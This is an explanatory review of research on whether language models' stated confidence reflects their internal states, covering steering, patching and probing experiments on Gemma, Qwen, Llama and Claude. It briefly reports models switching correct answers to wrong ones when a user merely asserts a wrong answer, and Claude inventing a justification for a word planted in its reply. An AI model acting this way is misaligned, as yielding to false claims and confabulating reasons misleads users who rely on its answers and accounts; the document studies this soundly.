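People express doubt in phrases more often than in numbers, and a model that writes "I think it was 1961" has also stated some confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a way to compare the confidence such phrases convey with how well repeated replies agree. They measure agreement as the share of repeated replies that don't contradict the answer, so "August 4, 1961" counts as agreeing with "1961". A separate language model then estimates how likely the claim would seem to a reader, based only on the wording of the original reply. Yona and colleagues call this estimate the reply's decisiveness.

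faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − sample agreement|

If eight samples in ten are consistent with "1961" and the wording suggests 70% confidence, the score for that claim is 0.9.

Models repeat many of their answers almost every time they are sampled, so a model that always sounded certain could get a high average score even if its stated confidence didn't track sample agreement. Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) corrects for this by sorting answers into levels of sample agreement and giving every level equal weight. For a model that always sounds certain, the gap between stated confidence and agreement is then 0 where agreement is complete and 1 where there is none. Its average gap is 0.5, and its cMFG is also 0.5.

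Yona and colleagues report scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current leading models, without a breakdown by model, and conclude that the models' wording follows their internal confidence only weakly. The formula supports an even less favourable reading. Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence, which is correct for a model that always sounds certain. But a model that worded every answer as if it were 50% sure would have an average gap of 0.25 and a cMFG of 0.75, higher than any of the reported scores, and its wording would carry no information either. A model that scores 0.7 may track its uncertainty a little or just hedge everything a little. Telling which requires knowing how its wording varies with agreement, and a single score doesn't include that.

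Yona and colleagues argue that faithful wording should be easier to achieve than factual accuracy, because the model has to match only its own internal state, not the outside world. This is reasonable for short answers, but a single run of a long calculation doesn't contain the information needed to estimate how often repeated samples would agree.

### Four signals in one conversation

The signals have more chances to diverge over a conversation. *Not One Belief* (Tran, October 2026) measures how four of them change when a user follows up on a model's short answer: the stated confidence, the token probability of the answer, P(True), and a probe for correctness that Tran fitted to first answers and then left unchanged. The main test used Qwen 2.5 7B and 200 trivia questions, and just under 60% of the model's first answers were correct.

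| The user's second message | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 57% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Calls the answer correct and asks again | 57% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Disagrees and offers a wrong answer | 45% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Disagrees and offers the right answer | 85% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

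The model's stated confidence fell after all four messages, including the one that brought its accuracy to 85%. When the user only asked again, token probability rose while accuracy stayed about the same. The rise may reflect the preceding text rather than greater certainty about the facts, because that text now included the model's first answer, and models assign a higher probability to a phrase that has already appeared.

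The third message also changed which signals best separated right from wrong answers. Before it, stated confidence barely did so (AUROC 0.56), while token probability, the probe and P(True) were all near 0.85. Afterwards, stated confidence rose to 0.73, token probability and the probe fell to about 0.63 and 0.65, and P(True) stayed at 0.86. The ECE of stated confidence improved from 0.50 to 0.38, but Tran rightly doesn't count this as better calibration. Stated confidence averaged 0.28 before the message, when accuracy was 0.59, and 0.10 after it, when accuracy was 0.44, so it stayed about 0.3 too low.

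A mean of 0.28 is oddly low. Kim and Kang's five chat models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, stated an average confidence of 0.91 for correct answers and 0.81 for wrong ones. The two studies used different prompts and questions, and the gap between their results suggests that a model's level of stated confidence is not a fixed trait.

Tran concludes that the four signals can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence. That conclusion is better supported than the particular pattern, which varied between models. Stated confidence fell after all four messages only in Qwen 2.5 7B, while in Microsoft's Phi-4 it rose after all four. Tran had preregistered a prediction that stated confidence would rise when the user argued for a wrong answer. The prediction failed, and Tran then compared the signals because of what the data showed, labeling the comparison exploratory.

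### Swapping the answer

Another approach is to keep the question and change the answer. Kim and Kang used their confidence prompt, wrote an answer after "Guess:", and let the model fill in only the probability. The prompt didn't tell the model who had written the answer. When they put back the model's own answer, about 97% of the probabilities were unchanged, so the procedure itself has very little effect on stated confidence.

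They then compared the correct answer from the question set with a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average. The two received equal confidence in 46% of cases, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. In a check using 412 wrong options from the question sets themselves, the margin was slightly larger, at 0.083.

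Kim and Kang cite a related finding by Seo, Lim and Kim (2026) that a model's stated confidence can be largely independent of its answer. Judging by its title, *ADVICE: Answer-Dependent Verbalized Confidence Estimation*, that paper proposes making the estimate depend on the answer.

Kim and Kang's results suggest a limit to this independence. When no other model had given a different wrong answer, they substituted the answer to an unrelated question, and the average confidence was 0.183. These were mostly easier questions, so the comparison with the other averages is loose, but the drop is too large for the models' confidence to depend on the question alone. Their confidence distinguishes absurd answers from sensible ones far better than it distinguishes right answers from sensible wrong ones.

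Wording affected confidence more than correctness did. The trivia set lists several accepted forms of many answers. The main form might be "Mark Twain", for example, and an alternative "Samuel Clemens". The main form received 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative listed, although both were correct. When Kim and Kang used the alternative form of the correct answer, the plausible wrong answer received 0.019 more confidence than the correct one.

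This may be less arbitrary than it looks, because when a model answered correctly by itself, its answer matched the main form 77% of the time and the alternative 18% of the time. The models were more confident in the wording they would probably have used. Stated confidence may therefore depend partly on how well an answer fits what the model was about to write, which would connect it to the answering process. It would also make confidence a poor guide to the truth whenever someone else has phrased the answer. Kim and Kang's comparison doesn't distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that the models give higher figures to common names than to rare ones.

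### Authorship, agreement and the assistant's role

Kadavath and colleagues had noticed that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible. Kim and Kang found a similar but modest preference. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the correct answer, and 0.044 more than another model's wrong answer.

Agreement with the answer explains this better than a model's preference for its own work, and Kim and Kang also favour that explanation. The parameters that led the model to write "Sydney" also lead it to rate "Sydney" highly, whoever typed it. The prompt contained no information about who had written the answer, and identical text produces identical internal states. Results on the questions that models got right also support this explanation. If models favoured answers because they had written them, they should rate their own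 correct answers higher than the same answers in someone else's wording. The difference was 0.005, too small to distinguish from zero.

Chat software does mark who said what, however, and this has a much larger effect. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, put the same answer either in the assistant's message or in the user's message and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They tested six open chat models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on a large set of multiple-choice questions, and asked for confidence in three ways. The answer got more confidence in the assistant's message in every case:

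| How they measured confidence | Average increase | Smallest and largest increase by model |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.070 to 0.312 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.015 to 0.354 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.025 to 0.461 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias, but it can occur even when the model didn't produce the answer. They placed each question's four options in the assistant's message in turn, including ones the model would never have chosen. The average increase over the four options was 0.268. If only the model's preferred option had gained, it would have had to gain 1.07, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the other options must have gained too.

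Here a label in the text raises the stated confidence, even when the label is misleading. Why this happens is an open question. In ordinary conversation, an assistant usually stands by what it has just said, while a user who proposes an answer is often asking for a check. A model could have learned this pattern from its training text, and the effect would then be mostly a habit of speech. Simple distrust of users does not explain the effect in every model. In Tran's experiment, 77 of 200 replies changed from right to wrong when a user merely stated a wrong answer.

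Moving the answer to the user's message also reduced ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence, and they recommend the move as an easy correction. But they asked for confidence in all four options of every question, so only a quarter of the rated answers were correct. If confidence starts out much too high, almost anything that lowers it will improve ECE, even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

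### What a match or a mismatch can mean

Even a strong correlation between stated confidence and token probability wouldn't establish that one comes from the other, because both depend on how hard the question is. For example, a model might state one fixed confidence for all questions about capital cities and a lower one for all questions about medieval bishops. If its token probabilities were also lower for bishops, the two measures would correlate. Stated confidence would also correlate with agreement across repeated samples, since models tend to vary their answers more on hard questions.

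Comparing several answers to the same question removes this influence, so swapped answers are more informative than most of the correlations. If confidence changes with the answer, the model has taken the answer's text into account. But any competent reader of the question and answer would do the same, so the change doesn't show whether the model used its states from just before the answer or evaluated the finished text from scratch.

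A weak correlation is just as hard to interpret. A model might state 90% whenever an internal signal is between 0.6 and 0.99, and 40% whenever the signal is lower. On easy questions, where the signal is rarely below 0.6, the model would state 90% nearly every time, so the correlation between stated confidence and the signal would be close to zero even though the signal determined every stated figure.

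The researcher may also have chosen the wrong internal quantity, as in the Paris example. Rechecking an answer can also justify a stated confidence far from the token probability. If a model writes an answer with a probability of 0.55, then retrieves a fact that confirms it and states 95%, the two numbers differ even though the model has used its internal states well.

Ni and colleagues suggest that stated confidence does worse than token probability because the model has no access to the probabilities of the answer it has generated. The model can't access the final probabilities, but it can still use most of the internal states from which it computed them. A low correlation between stated confidence and token probability could mean that the model ignores those states, reads them imperfectly, or extracts other information from them.

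## Tracing the confidence figure inside the model

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model retrieves a cached confidence figure or computes one just in time. They changed the model's internal states at single positions, without changing the text, and measured the effect on the confidence it stated. They worked mostly with Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions.

Four positions in the prompt matter: the colon just before the answer; the line break just after the answer (the post-answer position); the next token, which served as a control; and the last colon of the prompt (the reporting position). This last colon follows the word "Confidence", and the model produces one of the ten phrases there. Over a hundred tokens of instructions, including the list of phrases, lie between the line break and the reporting position.

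If the model works out its confidence only when asked, there is no confidence signal at the line break to change. If it stores a signal there and retrieves it later, changing the state at the line break should change the figure. Changes at the line break should also affect the figure in earlier layers than changes at the reporting position do, because the signal has to form before the model can retrieve it.

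### Steering

Steering means adding a chosen direction to an internal state. To find a direction for confidence, Kumaran and colleagues took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and compared the average states:

direction = average state ("Almost certain") − average state ("No chance")

steered state = state + strength × direction

All 50 answers were correct, so the direction separates high from low stated confidence, not right answers from wrong ones. The researchers scaled the direction to 3% of the size of the state and applied it at strengths of 2 and 5 on 200 other questions, pushing towards either high or low confidence.

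Steering towards high confidence at the line break raised the stated figure, and steering towards low confidence lowered it. The effects peaked in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and later, in layers 30 to 35, at the reporting position, as cached retrieval predicts. Steering also had an effect at the answer's last token, but none at its first token, at the token after the line break, or at a colon in the middle of the instructions.

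Steering can push a state so far from normal that the model malfunctions, but this is unlikely to explain the effect on confidence, because equally large pushes at the next token had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues also report that all their changes stayed within the natural variation between trials, but their table doesn't quite support this for the stronger setting. In that setting, the cosine similarity between the steered and original states (1 means that they point in exactly the same direction) was 0.992 to 0.994, while states from different trials normally have a similarity of 0.998 or more.

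### Restoring and erasing states

Patching copies a state from one run of the model into another. Kumaran and colleagues took 200 high-confidence answers and replaced the input vectors of each answer's tokens with averages from other trials, so the model could no longer identify the answer. Its stated confidence fell to the lowest phrase. They then restored the original state at one position in one layer.

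If the model works out its confidence only when asked, restoring the line break should have little effect, because the answer is still unreadable then. Restoring it at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none (−1.4%). If confidence had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, for example, recovering 24.3% of the loss would raise it to about 0.24. Restoring the reporting position in late layers recovered nearly all the lost confidence, but that was bound to happen because the model computes its output directly from that state.

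Recovery reached only a quarter of the full amount, partly because every other position still carried the effects of the scrambled answer. The patching result is evidence that the line break contributes, but it doesn't establish that cached retrieval is the main route.

Noising is the reverse test. It replaces a state with an average over many trials, half with high confidence and half with low, to see whether the confidence report depends on the information in that state. Noising the state at the line break partially disrupted the report, most at layer 25. Noising the reporting position disrupted it after layer 30, and noising the next token had no effect.

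### Swapping states between questions

The line break might store only the answer, not an assessment of it. To check, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's state at the line break in one trial with the state from the same position in another, leaving the text of the question and answer unchanged. If the line break stored only the answer, the replacement should cause about the same disruption whatever the confidence in the trial it came from. If it stored confidence, the replacement should move the model's stated confidence toward that of the trial it came from.

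The confidence figure moved towards the confidence of the trial that supplied the state, and it moved more than it did in swaps between trials of similar confidence. The effect peaked at layer 26. The same pattern appeared in later layers at the reporting position, but it didn't appear at all at the token after the line break.

The swaps don't quite support Kumaran and colleagues' conclusion that the line break holds confidence and not merely features of the content that correlate with it. The comparison rules out the peculiarities of any one answer as the explanation, but a swap also carries over whatever high-confidence answers tend to have in common, such as a familiar name. A stored signal for "familiar name" would raise confidence in the new trial just as a stored confidence signal would. This matters because a just-in-time process could use stored familiarity as an input. The swaps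 also don't show whether the signal estimates correctness or reflects commitment to the answer, which later decisions can test better.

### What the states contain

Token probabilities predict stated confidence poorly, which is evidence against it being a readout of the probabilities behind the answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, along with the log-probabilities of the first and last tokens. These six measures together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The states at the line break explained a further 38%, for a total of about 48%. In a separate analysis with a differently tuned regression, the line-break states alone explained about 75%.

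The comparison is uneven because the token probabilities came from the run in which Gemma answered, while the states came from the later run in which it rated the answer. Gemma also stated its confidence in the first run, and its two ratings of the same answer correlated at only 0.63. But using the confidence from the first run doesn't help the readout account, because mean token probability explained even less of that confidence (4.9%) than of the confidence stated in the second run (8.4%).

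The 38% also comes from layer 40, well past the layers where changes at the line break had the most effect on the confidence figure, so the states that best predict the figure may not be the ones that produce it. Probes could also predict the figure from the token after the line break, although no intervention at that token changed it.

The colon before the answer tests more directly whether the confidence figure comes from the signals that selected the answer. Steering, patching and noising at that colon had no effect on the figure. The model's state there explained about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break. The model has processed the whole question by the colon, so a signal that only estimated the question's difficulty could already be present. Most of the information that predicts the figure appears only once the answer is in the text.

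### Blocking attention

Attention blocking sets chosen attention weights to zero, so one position can no longer get information directly from another. If the model works out its confidence at the reporting position, blocking that position's attention to the question and answer should change the figure. If the model instead retrieves a signal stored at the line break, blocking the reporting position's attention to the line break should change the figure.

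With the ten-phrase prompt, neither cut had more effect than the control, which cut the reporting position off from the token after the line break. Kumaran and colleagues suspected the signal was travelling through the long instructions, so they wrote a short prompt to have the model give its confidence as a single digit from 0 to 9 soon after the answer.

| Prompt | Connection removed | Outputs changed |
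|---|---|---|
| Ten phrases | Reporting position to question and answer | About 10%, same as control |
| Ten phrases | Reporting position to line break | No effect |
| Ten phrases | All later positions to line break | 20% |
| Ten phrases | All later positions to the last answer token | 50% |
| Ten phrases | The same, except that the line break keeps its access | 20% |
| Ten phrases | All later positions to the whole answer | 70% |
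| Ten phrases | The same, except that the line break keeps its access | 40% |
| Single digit | Reporting position to question and answer | About 10%, same as control |
| Single digit | Reporting position to line break | About 21% |
| Single digit | Line break to answer | About 20% |

With the short prompt, cutting the line break off from the answer had the largest effect around layers 22 to 28, while cutting the reporting position off from the line break had the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. Information apparently passes from the answer to the line break, then to the reporting position. The effect is modest, since about four in five outputs stayed the same even at the peak.

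Kumaran and colleagues say that these results rule out just-in-time computation. The results are good evidence against it at the reporting position, but the rows for the whole answer suggest that it could happen elsewhere. When the line break was the only later position that could draw on the answer, 40% of outputs still changed, so some of the information behind the figure must normally bypass the line break. Cutting the reporting position's own link to the answer made no difference, so that information probably travels through the instructions. If the model assesses its answer while processing "classify your confidence", that is still just-in-time computation, because the request has already begun, and cutting one link at the end of the prompt wouldn't reveal it. The short prompt leaves fewer tokens where this could happen, but it doesn't remove them all.

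The null results before the answer also warrant caution. When blocking the line break failed with the long prompt, Kumaran and colleagues attributed the failure to redundancy, meaning that other positions held the same information. Redundancy could also hide a contribution from the colon, but that explanation is less convincing because steering at the colon had no effect either, while steering at the line break worked despite any redundancy.

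### What comes before the answer in the prompt

The claim that Gemma evaluates its answers automatically depends on the text before the line break. In the rating prompt, the request for confidence comes after the answer, but the prompt opens by introducing a question "together with an answer you previously provided". People seldom show someone an old answer without wanting an opinion on it, so a model that has learned this from its training text might start judging the answer before it reaches the request.

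The answers came from an earlier run with nearly the same instructions, except that the request for confidence came at the start. Because the preceding text differed, pasting in the answers did not reproduce the states from the answering run. In the answering run, Gemma already had instructions to state its confidence, whereas in the rating run it processed the finished answer before getting them. It is a reasonable guess that the same signal forms at the end of an answer when no one has mentioned confidence or earlier answers, but the experiments didn't test this.

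The prompts also told Gemma not to reason or explain, which made the signal easier to trace. Kumaran and colleagues point out that many applications use models to grade answers in this way. They tried only one wording for each type of scale and did not test instructions to sound more or less certain.

Even with these limits, the experiments on Gemma are consistent with the figure reflecting an assessment of how well the answer suits the question, which the model computes at least partly before the figure is requested. Changing a state that precedes the request changes the figure in a predictable direction, so the figure doesn't seem to be generated from scratch on request. It also doesn't seem to be a record of how the model selected its answer, because the useful signal forms after the answer, draws on the answer's tokens, and is mostly independent of their probabilities.

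### Other prompts and models

The main pattern held when Gemma gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and on sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Kumaran and colleagues also repeated the steering, patching, noising and swap experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B. Changes at the line break again affected the stated confidence, and did so in earlier layers than changes at the reporting position, although steering had a weaker effect than in Gemma. They compared Qwen's "Likely" answers with its "Unlikely" ones, a narrower contrast than they used for Gemma.

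Magistral Small, the reasoning model, wrote out its reasoning before each answer. The rating prompt then included both the reasoning and the answer, and asked for a confidence phrase without further reasoning. When the question, reasoning and answer were all scrambled, restoring the state at the line break after the answer again recovered a substantial part of the lost confidence. Swaps also changed the stated confidence, mostly by raising it when it was low. This imbalance is probably because Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left few low-confidence trials.

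Erasing the line break had no effect in Magistral. Probe results suggest that the model could draw on its reasoning trace directly, because information about the coming figure built up over the trace, and the trace's last token held about as much of it as the line break did. Kumaran and colleagues count Magistral as a replication of cached retrieval. The line break does hold a usable signal, but the evidence that the model normally uses it is weaker, and they report no attention-blocking results for Magistral that could help settle the question.

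### Detecting and correcting errors

In a follow-up study from April 2026, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues asked whether the signal at the line break also helps a model detect its mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it each answer and had it judge whether the answer was correct by replying Y or N. Finally, they asked it for the correct answer.

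Token probability did not predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence was a better predictor (0.74), and a probe on the line break at layer 30 was better still (0.96). The probe used states from before the request to verify, and its score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma then favoured Y over N, so the verdict was largely settled by the end of the answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues take the gap between 0.74 and 0.96 as a sign that stated confidence reflects only part of what the model has stored, but some of the gap may arise because Gemma stated its confidence in a different run.

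This study also partly addresses the concern about leading prompts. The verification prompt has only the question and the label "Your answer:" before the answer, with no opening remark about an earlier reply. When Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues scrambled the answer, Gemma lost almost all its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the line break at layer 30 recovered about 74% of that ability, a much larger share than in the confidence experiments.

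But erasing the line break alone did no damage. Erasing the last token of the answer did severe damage in early and middle layers, and erasing both did more damage in some middle layers than erasing the last token alone. The evaluation seems to begin within the answer and to be copied to the line break, where the copy can replace much of the original. A single cache that the model fills and later reads is therefore too simple a description of this behaviour.

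Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues also showed Gemma wrong answers that another model, GPT-4o, had written, and labelled them "The candidate's answer". Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those from an unrelated subject, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers on the same set of questions. The gap is weak evidence that Gemma favours its own answers, because its wrong answers come only from questions it got wrong, while GPT-4o wrote wrong answers to every question, including the majority that Gemma could answer. When Gemma replaced one of GPT-4o's answers, its replacement was right 83% to 89% of the time.

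Gemma could evaluate answers it had never produced, and probes on the line break also predicted those verdicts (AUROC 0.98 or higher). An evaluation of whatever answer is in the text could explain this, but a record of how Gemma chose its own answer could not.

The evidence on self-correction is weaker. Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second. Both attempts used greedy decoding, so random sampling doesn't explain the gain. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues attribute it to the evaluation signal, which they think can favour an answer the model hadn't first selected. But the first prompt banned reasoning and the last one didn't. Gemma's second answers often included some reasoning, which could account for part of the gain.

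Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. In both groups, only about a third of the changes produced a correct answer. Stated confidence predicted which changes would succeed little better than chance (AUROC 0.52), while the probe reached 0.61. In Qwen, the figures were 0.53 and 0.68. In these trials, the line break therefore held only a little information about whether the model could fix a mistake.

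### A word planted in the model's reply

Gemma's confidence didn't respond to changes before the answer, but a different kind of judgement in Anthropic's Claude models did depend on earlier states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), the researcher gives Claude a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asks what word comes to mind. The researcher then fills in Claude's reply with an unrelated word, "bread", and asks whether Claude meant to say it. Claude typically apologizes and calls it an accident.

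Lindsey then reran the conversation, adding a direction for "bread" to the model's states over the original sentence, before the planted reply. He had found that direction by recording the states just before Claude replied to a request to talk about bread, then subtracting the average for other words. This time, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as the word it had intended. It also made up a reason, a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the painting.

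Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the matching concept reduced how often models disowned the planted word. The reduction was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the other models showed a smaller one. In Opus 4.1, the reduction depended on the layer where the concept was added and peaked slightly past the middle of the model. Adding the concept after the planted word, during the question about whether the model had meant it, didn't have a similar effect.

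In another test from the same paper, Lindsey injected a concept and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models he tested claimed to notice one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how this kind of detection works. The injected concept activates features in the next few layers, and these suppress later features that otherwise favour the answer "No". That paper cautions that the setting is highly artificial and that other kinds of introspection may work differently.

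Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary for general readers, concludes from the "bread" test that the model checks its earlier intentions rather than just rereading what it said. The evidence fits that conclusion, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Lindsey injected the concept over the sentence, so the sentence itself may have seemed related to bread, which would make the word a sensible reply. The model could then have judged how well the reply fit the sentence without storing any intention. Models could still repeat the sentence correctly under this kind of injection, so the injection hadn't overwritten the words, but it could have changed their associations.

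Lindsey describes a range of possibilities between recomputing the likely reply from the text and consulting a stored prediction. He also warns that he used only one or a few prompts per experiment, that the directions may have meanings other than the intended ones, and that such injections never occur in training. He calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

The "bread" result is compatible with the null results in Gemma. A model needs information about what came before a reply to judge whether it was intended, but it can judge whether an answer is correct by how well it fits the question. The result does raise the possibility that a model bases its confidence on a comparison between the answer it was about to give, represented at the colon, and the answer in the text. Kumaran and colleagues wouldn't have found such a comparison by restoring the colon's activations while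 the answer was still scrambled, since there was nothing to compare them with. Their steering there added a general direction for confidence rather than support for a particular answer. Erasing the colon's activations should have disturbed a comparison and didn't, but they erased only one layer at a time. The Gemma experiments left out a closer equivalent of Lindsey's test, which would add support for "Sydney" at the colon and then ask the model how likely "Sydney" is to be correct.

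## Internal signals of correctness that the stated figure leaves out

A probe on Gemma's activations at the line break after an answer was much better than the model's stated confidence at predicting which wrong answers the model would reject. Probes trained to predict correctness often have a similar advantage over stated confidence. Several research groups conclude that models contain information about their own errors that they don't report, though whether this follows depends on what a successful probe shows.

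### How researchers train and test a probe

A probe, the simple classifier that researchers fit to internal states, gives every number in a state a weight. The fitting procedure chooses the weights so that the weighted sum tends to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones:

score = weight 1 × number 1 + weight 2 × number 2 + … + constant

The probe's weights define a direction in the space of internal states, and the score measures how far along that direction a state lies. A probe can also predict a quantity, such as the confidence percentage a model outputs. For this, researchers often use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights so that the probe relies less on accidental patterns.

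A probe can pick up accidental patterns, because a state contains thousands of numbers and some combination of them will fit almost any set of labels. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on answers left out of the fitting and by comparing it with a probe fitted to shuffled labels. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how Hewitt and Liang used this comparison: a probe can succeed on shuffled labels only by memorizing, so the gap between the two scores is better evidence of what the state encodes than the score on the real labels alone.

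Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues checked whether their probe might also rely on simple features of the text. They fitted a classifier to the lengths of the questions and answers and to 200 word statistics from them. It predicted Gemma's verdicts on its answers barely better than chance (AUROC 0.56), so the probe must have used something less superficial.

Question difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation for a probe's success. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) addresses this by comparing several attempts at the same problem. It studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. The probe's score is the share of comparisons in which it rates a successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same problem, so difficulty can't raise the score. The reported scores are still slightly too high, because the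 study chose the best layer using those same scores.

### Readable information that the model may not use

A probe is a separate program that researchers fit using an answer key the model doesn't have. Suppose the model's internal state contains traces of an obscure name, an unusual date and a strong second candidate. A probe can learn that this combination usually goes with wrong answers, even if nothing in the model combines the three. The probe's success would then show that the state contains the information needed to estimate whether the answer is correct, but not that the model has made that estimate.

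Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between the probe and the model a main limitation of probing. He reviews experiments that removed a property that a probe had found in a model's states, and this didn't necessarily reduce the model's performance on its original task by much.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the positions representing the objects changed the model's answer, although probes could read little about the count there. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from those positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer, much as with the token after the line break in Gemma.

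*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, recommends intervening on a probe's direction as well as reading it. If the model depends on the signal, removing it should damage the behaviour in question more than it damages unrelated behaviours.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the direction that predicts accuracy with the one that predicts stated confidence. They used Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four question sets covering mathematics, academic subjects, trivia and popular misconceptions. One prompt asked only for an answer. Another told the model not to solve the problem, but to rate its confidence that it could. They recorded the model's internal state at the last token of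 each prompt, before it had written anything.

Miao and Ungar ran each question 50 times and measured accuracy as the share of correct answers. In the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, the score along a single direction at layer 21 correlated with this share at r = 0.80. On held-out questions, the best probes explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence. Yet the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

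Suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers, x and y, where x predicts accuracy and y determines stated confidence. The directions for accuracy and stated confidence are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0, so changing y changes the stated figure without changing x. If one question produces the state (0.9, 0.8) and another produces (0.2, 0.8), the model states 80% for both, although it would answer the first correctly nine times in ten and the second only twice in ten.

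However, orthogonal directions alone don't make the stated figure uninformative. If every question fell on the diagonal, at points such as (0.2, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.9), the stated figures would be perfect and the directions would still be at right angles. How informative the figure is depends on how real questions are spread out, and Miao and Ungar's further checks are better evidence of that than the cosine. They extracted ten directions for each quantity and measured the strongest correlation between combinations of the leading five from each set. It was 0.40 in one layer and between 0.23 and 0.36 in most others, which is weak but clearly above zero. When they removed all ten accuracy directions from the states, a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power.

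Chance alone would also produce a cosine near zero. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine within 0.04 of zero about 97% of the time. So the result doesn't suggest that the model actively separates its accuracy signal from its stated confidence.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains the information needed for an accurate confidence figure but doesn't use it. Steering Llama along the confidence direction moved its average confidence on trivia questions from 48% down to 18% or up to 88%, which is causal evidence that this direction affects the stated figure. But they built the direction from runs with added instructions, including one that told the model to assume it was probably wrong, so it may partly represent compliance with a request to sound unsure. They report no matching experiment on the accuracy direction. If steering along that direction left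 the stated figure unchanged, the claim that the model doesn't use the signal would be much stronger.

### Making the figure match the probe

Miao and Ungar used the two directions to correct stated confidence. Their method first takes a score from the accuracy direction at the end of the question and converts it to an expected accuracy. It then picks the steering strength at which the model's average stated confidence on other questions was closest to that expected accuracy. On mathematics problems, for example, Qwen's average stated confidence was 66% without steering and about 36% at a strength of −0.5, so a problem with an expected accuracy of 36% would get a strength of around −0.5. The model states its confidence 50 times under this steering, and the average is the corrected figure.

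On mathematics problems, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but by these figures the error fell by a factor of 3.4 for Qwen and 10.6 for Mistral, with Llama in between at 4.0.

The improvement depends mainly on the probe, because the method chooses whatever strength makes the model state roughly what the probe predicts. Printing the probe's estimate directly would be simpler and might work as well. The experiment shows that outside software can read a useful signal and control what the model states, but not whether the model could learn to connect the two by itself.

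### Solving and rating in one reply

Miao and Ungar used a third prompt to have the model rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply. For this comparison, they computed new directions. The confidence direction was the average state on high-confidence questions minus the average on low-confidence questions, and the accuracy direction was the average on high-accuracy questions minus the average on low-accuracy questions. Directions computed this way reflect everything that differs between the groups, so if a model tends to be more confident about easier questions, the two will point partly the same way, even when the directions from ridge regression are orthogonal.

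With the rating-only prompt, the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of stated confidence and correctness reached +0.26 at layer 21. With the combined prompt, it was negative in every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15, so questions that got high confidence tended to have internal states like those of questions the model usually gets wrong. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model wrongly treats signs of effort as signs of competence.

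The timing is a problem for that explanation. The combined prompt tells the model to give its rating before solving the problem, and the states come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. Part of the reversal could also come from the difference in how the two prompts end. The rating-only prompt ends with "Confidence:", where the model is about to write the figure, while the combined prompt ends with instructions for formatting the answer.

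Still, answering and stating confidence seem to interfere with each other somehow. When Miao and Ungar steered the model's confidence while it did both in one run, its accuracy fell, and it fell further with stronger steering. Their correction method therefore asks for confidence in a separate run.

### Components that push confidence up

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence in wrong answers. They mainly studied two chat models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered a question and then gave a confidence figure from 0 to 99.

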